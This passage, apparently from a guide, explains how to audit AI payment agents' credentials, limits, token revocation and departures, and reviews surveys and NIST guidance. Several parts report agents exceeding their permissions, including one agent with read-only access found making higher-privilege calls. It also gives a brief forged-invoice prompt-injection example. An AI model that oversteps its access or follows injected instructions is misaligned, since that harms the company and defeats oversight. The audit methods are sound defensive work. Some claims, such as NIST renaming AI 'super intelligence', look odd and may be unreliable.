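A limit of 4.9% is still rather high. At a company whose agents prepare 1,000 payments a day, it would allow up to 49 untraceable payments a day. A sample of 60 is enough for a first check, but I would expect a company that relies on these records in disputes to test 300.

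The sample has to be random. Sixty payments from a single day provide evidence only about that day, and a sample chosen by the finance department provides very little evidence. Payments also need to be sampled separately from routine actions like opening emails. If only 2% of an agent's actions are payments, a sample of 60 actions will contain about one payment.

If one of the 60 payments is untraceable, the company has failed. Drawing another 33 payments after each failure would give the company a second chance and let it pass too often. A test that allows one failure in 93 also puts the limit at 5%, but it is valid only if the auditor chose 93 at the start.

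### Trying what the agent must not do

The auditor should send the forbidden requests directly, using the agent's credential, rather than asking the agent to make them. If the agent declines to pay 5,001 euros, the auditor still doesn't know whether the finance system would have accepted the payment.

Each request should break only one rule, so that the auditor can tell which control stopped it:

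- a payment of 5,001 euros to a verified account
- a payment of 100 euros to an account that the company owns but has never verified
- a second payment for the same invoice
- a change to a supplier's bank details
- a payment that uses the supplier-check agent's credential

Test payments should go only to accounts the company owns, in case a control fails. The auditor also needs to send one permitted payment, for example of 4,999 euros. If the finance system refuses that too, it may have refused the others only because it was down.

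nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures* quotes a report of the kind of fault this test can catch. An agent was supposed to have read-only access, but during a production rollout its operators discovered that it was making calls with higher permissions.

To pass, a test must produce an alert as well as a refusal, because a refusal that is only logged may go unread. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) treats monitoring for unexpected activity and validating the monitors as two separate practices.

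For the token test, the auditor copies a live token to a second computer and uses it to read a harmless record. If this works, a thief could do the same, and the thief's actions would be logged as the agent's. Some finance systems can't check for proof of possession. A company with such a system should record the failure and reduce the risk in other ways, such as shortening the token's life.

### Timing a revocation and following a leaver

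To time a revocation, the auditor runs a script that sends a harmless request every second with the agent's current token and regularly tries to get a new token. An administrator then revokes the agent's access, and the auditor measures the time from the administrator's click to the last request that the finance system accepts. The script should also try any token that the supplier-check agent obtained through the payments agent. The auditor should schedule a small payment before the revocation and check whether it still goes out.

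The slowest run matters more than the average because, at 20 payments an hour of up to 5,000 euros each, every three minutes of delay can cost another 5,000 euros. Ten successful runs aren't enough. By the sampling formula, the system could still miss the target up to 26% of the time. A script can do 60 runs almost as easily as ten.

The auditor can also phone the sponsor on a Sunday, without warning, and ask them to stop a test agent. This measures how long it takes to find somebody who can click "revoke", which the script doesn't.

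The auditor can test how the company handles departures by inventing an employee with an agent, a shared connection and a scheduled task. The company removes this employee through its normal process, and the auditor then checks what is still running. It's also worth checking the last ten people who left, since they may have copied keys or set up tasks that nobody would think to give an invented employee. An agent that stops halfway through a payment run is also a failure, though less dangerous than an agent that keeps running under a former employee's name.

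### Passing on paper and failing in use

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined agencies' plans for "zero trust", the principle that an organisation should verify everything that tries to access its systems. GAO reported in *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) that almost all of the 22 agencies had such plans, but 17 hadn't fully addressed the selected federal guidance in them. GAO assessed the plans, so even the five agencies that did well could have systems that don't follow their plans.

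Dana's company could pass a similar review and still have a serious problem. Suppose it gives the payments agent its own identity in March but nobody cancels the old shared key. The developer left that key in the program as a fallback, so the agent uses it whenever the new sign-in fails. The register is complete and the policy is sound, yet some payments still go through under the old account. An auditor would probably notice this by sampling payments from the finance system, but not by reading documents alone.

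Approval records can also be misleading. They may show that a person approved all 200 changes to bank details last quarter, as the policy requires, but if most approvals took three seconds, nobody called the suppliers to confirm those changes. The auditor can look at approval times and the number of refusals, or submit a test change that a careful person would reject.

Managers' confidence isn't good evidence that the arrangements work. Claw Times, summarising a survey by Gravitee, reports that 82% of executives believed their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions, while only 21% of organisations could see what their agents were doing in real time. In a June 2026 survey of 107 organisations, VentureBeat found companies that were satisfied with their controls but preparing to replace them.

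A passing test result can also go out of date. For example, a developer might add a tool in April that bypasses a limit the auditor tested in January. The company should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or permissions, and run the automated tests every month. The people who built the controls can help with the tests, but they shouldn't choose the sample or decide whether the company passed.

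### How organisations fare

No published survey has run these tests across many companies. The available surveys rely on people's answers about their own organisations, and security vendors paid for most of them. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, questioned 919 executives and practitioners for its 2026 report. Salt Security questioned 327 security leaders in the first half of 2026, according to Claw Times. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* draws on just over 100 respondents. Arkose Labs also sells security products.

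The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, published three relevant surveys in 2026. Strata Identity commissioned the first, released in February. Zenity, which sells a security platform for AI, commissioned the second, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, released on 16 April. The third was released on 21 April.

| Subject | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown agents | 82% of enterprises had some | Cloud Security Alliance, April |
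| Inventory of agents and their connections | 21% had a full, current one | Akto |
| Communication between agents | 24% had full visibility | Gravitee, reported by nocode.tech |
| Traffic between machines | 48.9% had no visibility | Salt Security, reported by Claw Times |
| Agents exceeding their intended permissions | 53% of organisations had seen it | Cloud Security Alliance, April |
| Proving that an agent was involved in an incident | 26% were very confident they could | Arkose Labs |
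| Passing an audit of agents' behaviour or access | 84% doubted they could | Cloud Security Alliance, February |

The surveys all found that many companies can't see what their agents do, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. The same organisation published the two April surveys five days apart, yet the first found that 47% of respondents had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year and the second found 65%. Gravitee's figure is 88%, but it includes incidents that firms only suspected (CIO Dive, 2026). The surveys' sponsors also benefit from alarming results.

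Scanning software avoids relying on what people say they believe. Skverer (2025) examined 5,205 code repositories for servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*. About 53% of the servers relied on static keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Skverer works for Astrix, which released a tool for protecting such keys along with the results.

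The scan also has weaknesses. A language model read each project's README file, the introduction that developers write for users, rather than its code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. The model couldn't identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. Among those it could classify, about 86% used static credentials (53 / 61.5).

Skverer also selected popular projects, and a README shows what a developer suggests, which may differ from what a company does. The scan dates from October 2025, so it is better evidence of developers' early habits than of current practice. It still gives an auditor good reason to ask how each connected tool gets its key.

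Commercial products can have the same weakness. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* found that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot can use a static API key, though this figure doesn't show how many customers chose that method.

### Official guidance an auditor can use now

NIST hasn't finished any guidance on identity for AI agents, but some of its general guidance is final and applies to them. NIST now writes "super intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", which matters when searching for these documents. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires the change, so NIST renamed one document *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

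| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and token exchange | Finished IETF standards | Checking what a token contains and how a program got it |
| SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls | Finished | General requirements behind most of the tests |
| NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens | Final since 15 September 2026 | Checking how systems issue, verify and revoke tokens |
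| Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, October 2026, voluntary | Preparing for an agent that acts outside its task |
| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | Draft, February 2026 | Questions to ask, but no requirements |
| NIST's control overlays for agents | Planned | None yet |
| NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems | Draft, open for comment until 18 December 2026 | Ideas for attacks to try |

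SP 800-53 is useful even without mentioning agents, because it already has controls for least privilege (AC-6), non-repudiation (AU-10), an inventory of system components (CM-8) and departing staff (PS-4). An auditor can cite these when reporting that Dana's agent exceeded its limit or kept running after Dana left.

The token guidelines that NIST (2026) finalised in September come closer than any other finished guidance to covering agents' credentials. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover single sign-on, access through programming interfaces, and federation, in which one organisation accepts another's logins. They are written for federal agencies and cloud providers, but a private company can use them as a benchmark.

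The incident practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. If a forged invoice contains instructions for Dana's agent to pay a thief, the company has to handle it under its ordinary security procedures.

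NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) wants to demonstrate agent identity in its labs with commercial products and publish more specific, practical guidance (Hogan Lovells, 2026). The project would cover agents inside an enterprise but not untrusted agents from elsewhere, so it may not help with an agent that an outside firm runs to check suppliers.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper for this project received more than 600 formal responses. NIST used them in its August post about weak identity practices. Some respondents have products to sell. For example, SpruceID, which submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), builds identity wallets and credential platforms.

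Responses to a separate NIST request, on agent security in general, show more clearly what industry wants. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that respondents including Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation asked for agents to have unique verifiable credentials, narrowly scoped permissions and revocation at machine speed. They agreed that SP 800-63, NIST's guidelines on digital identity, was the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* that commenters also wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

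The NCCoE project is still at the planning stage. It has released a summary of the comments it received and takes feedback continuously, according to NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October, but it is a blog post, not a standard.

The control overlays would adapt SP 800-53 to particular kinds of AI, with one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. So far NIST has released only an annotated outline for predictive AI. The agent overlays have no requirements yet, so a vendor can't truthfully claim that its agent product complies with them.

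Industry groups have moved faster. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 in March. An auditor can borrow ideas from its recommendations, but following them doesn't mean a company has met an official standard.
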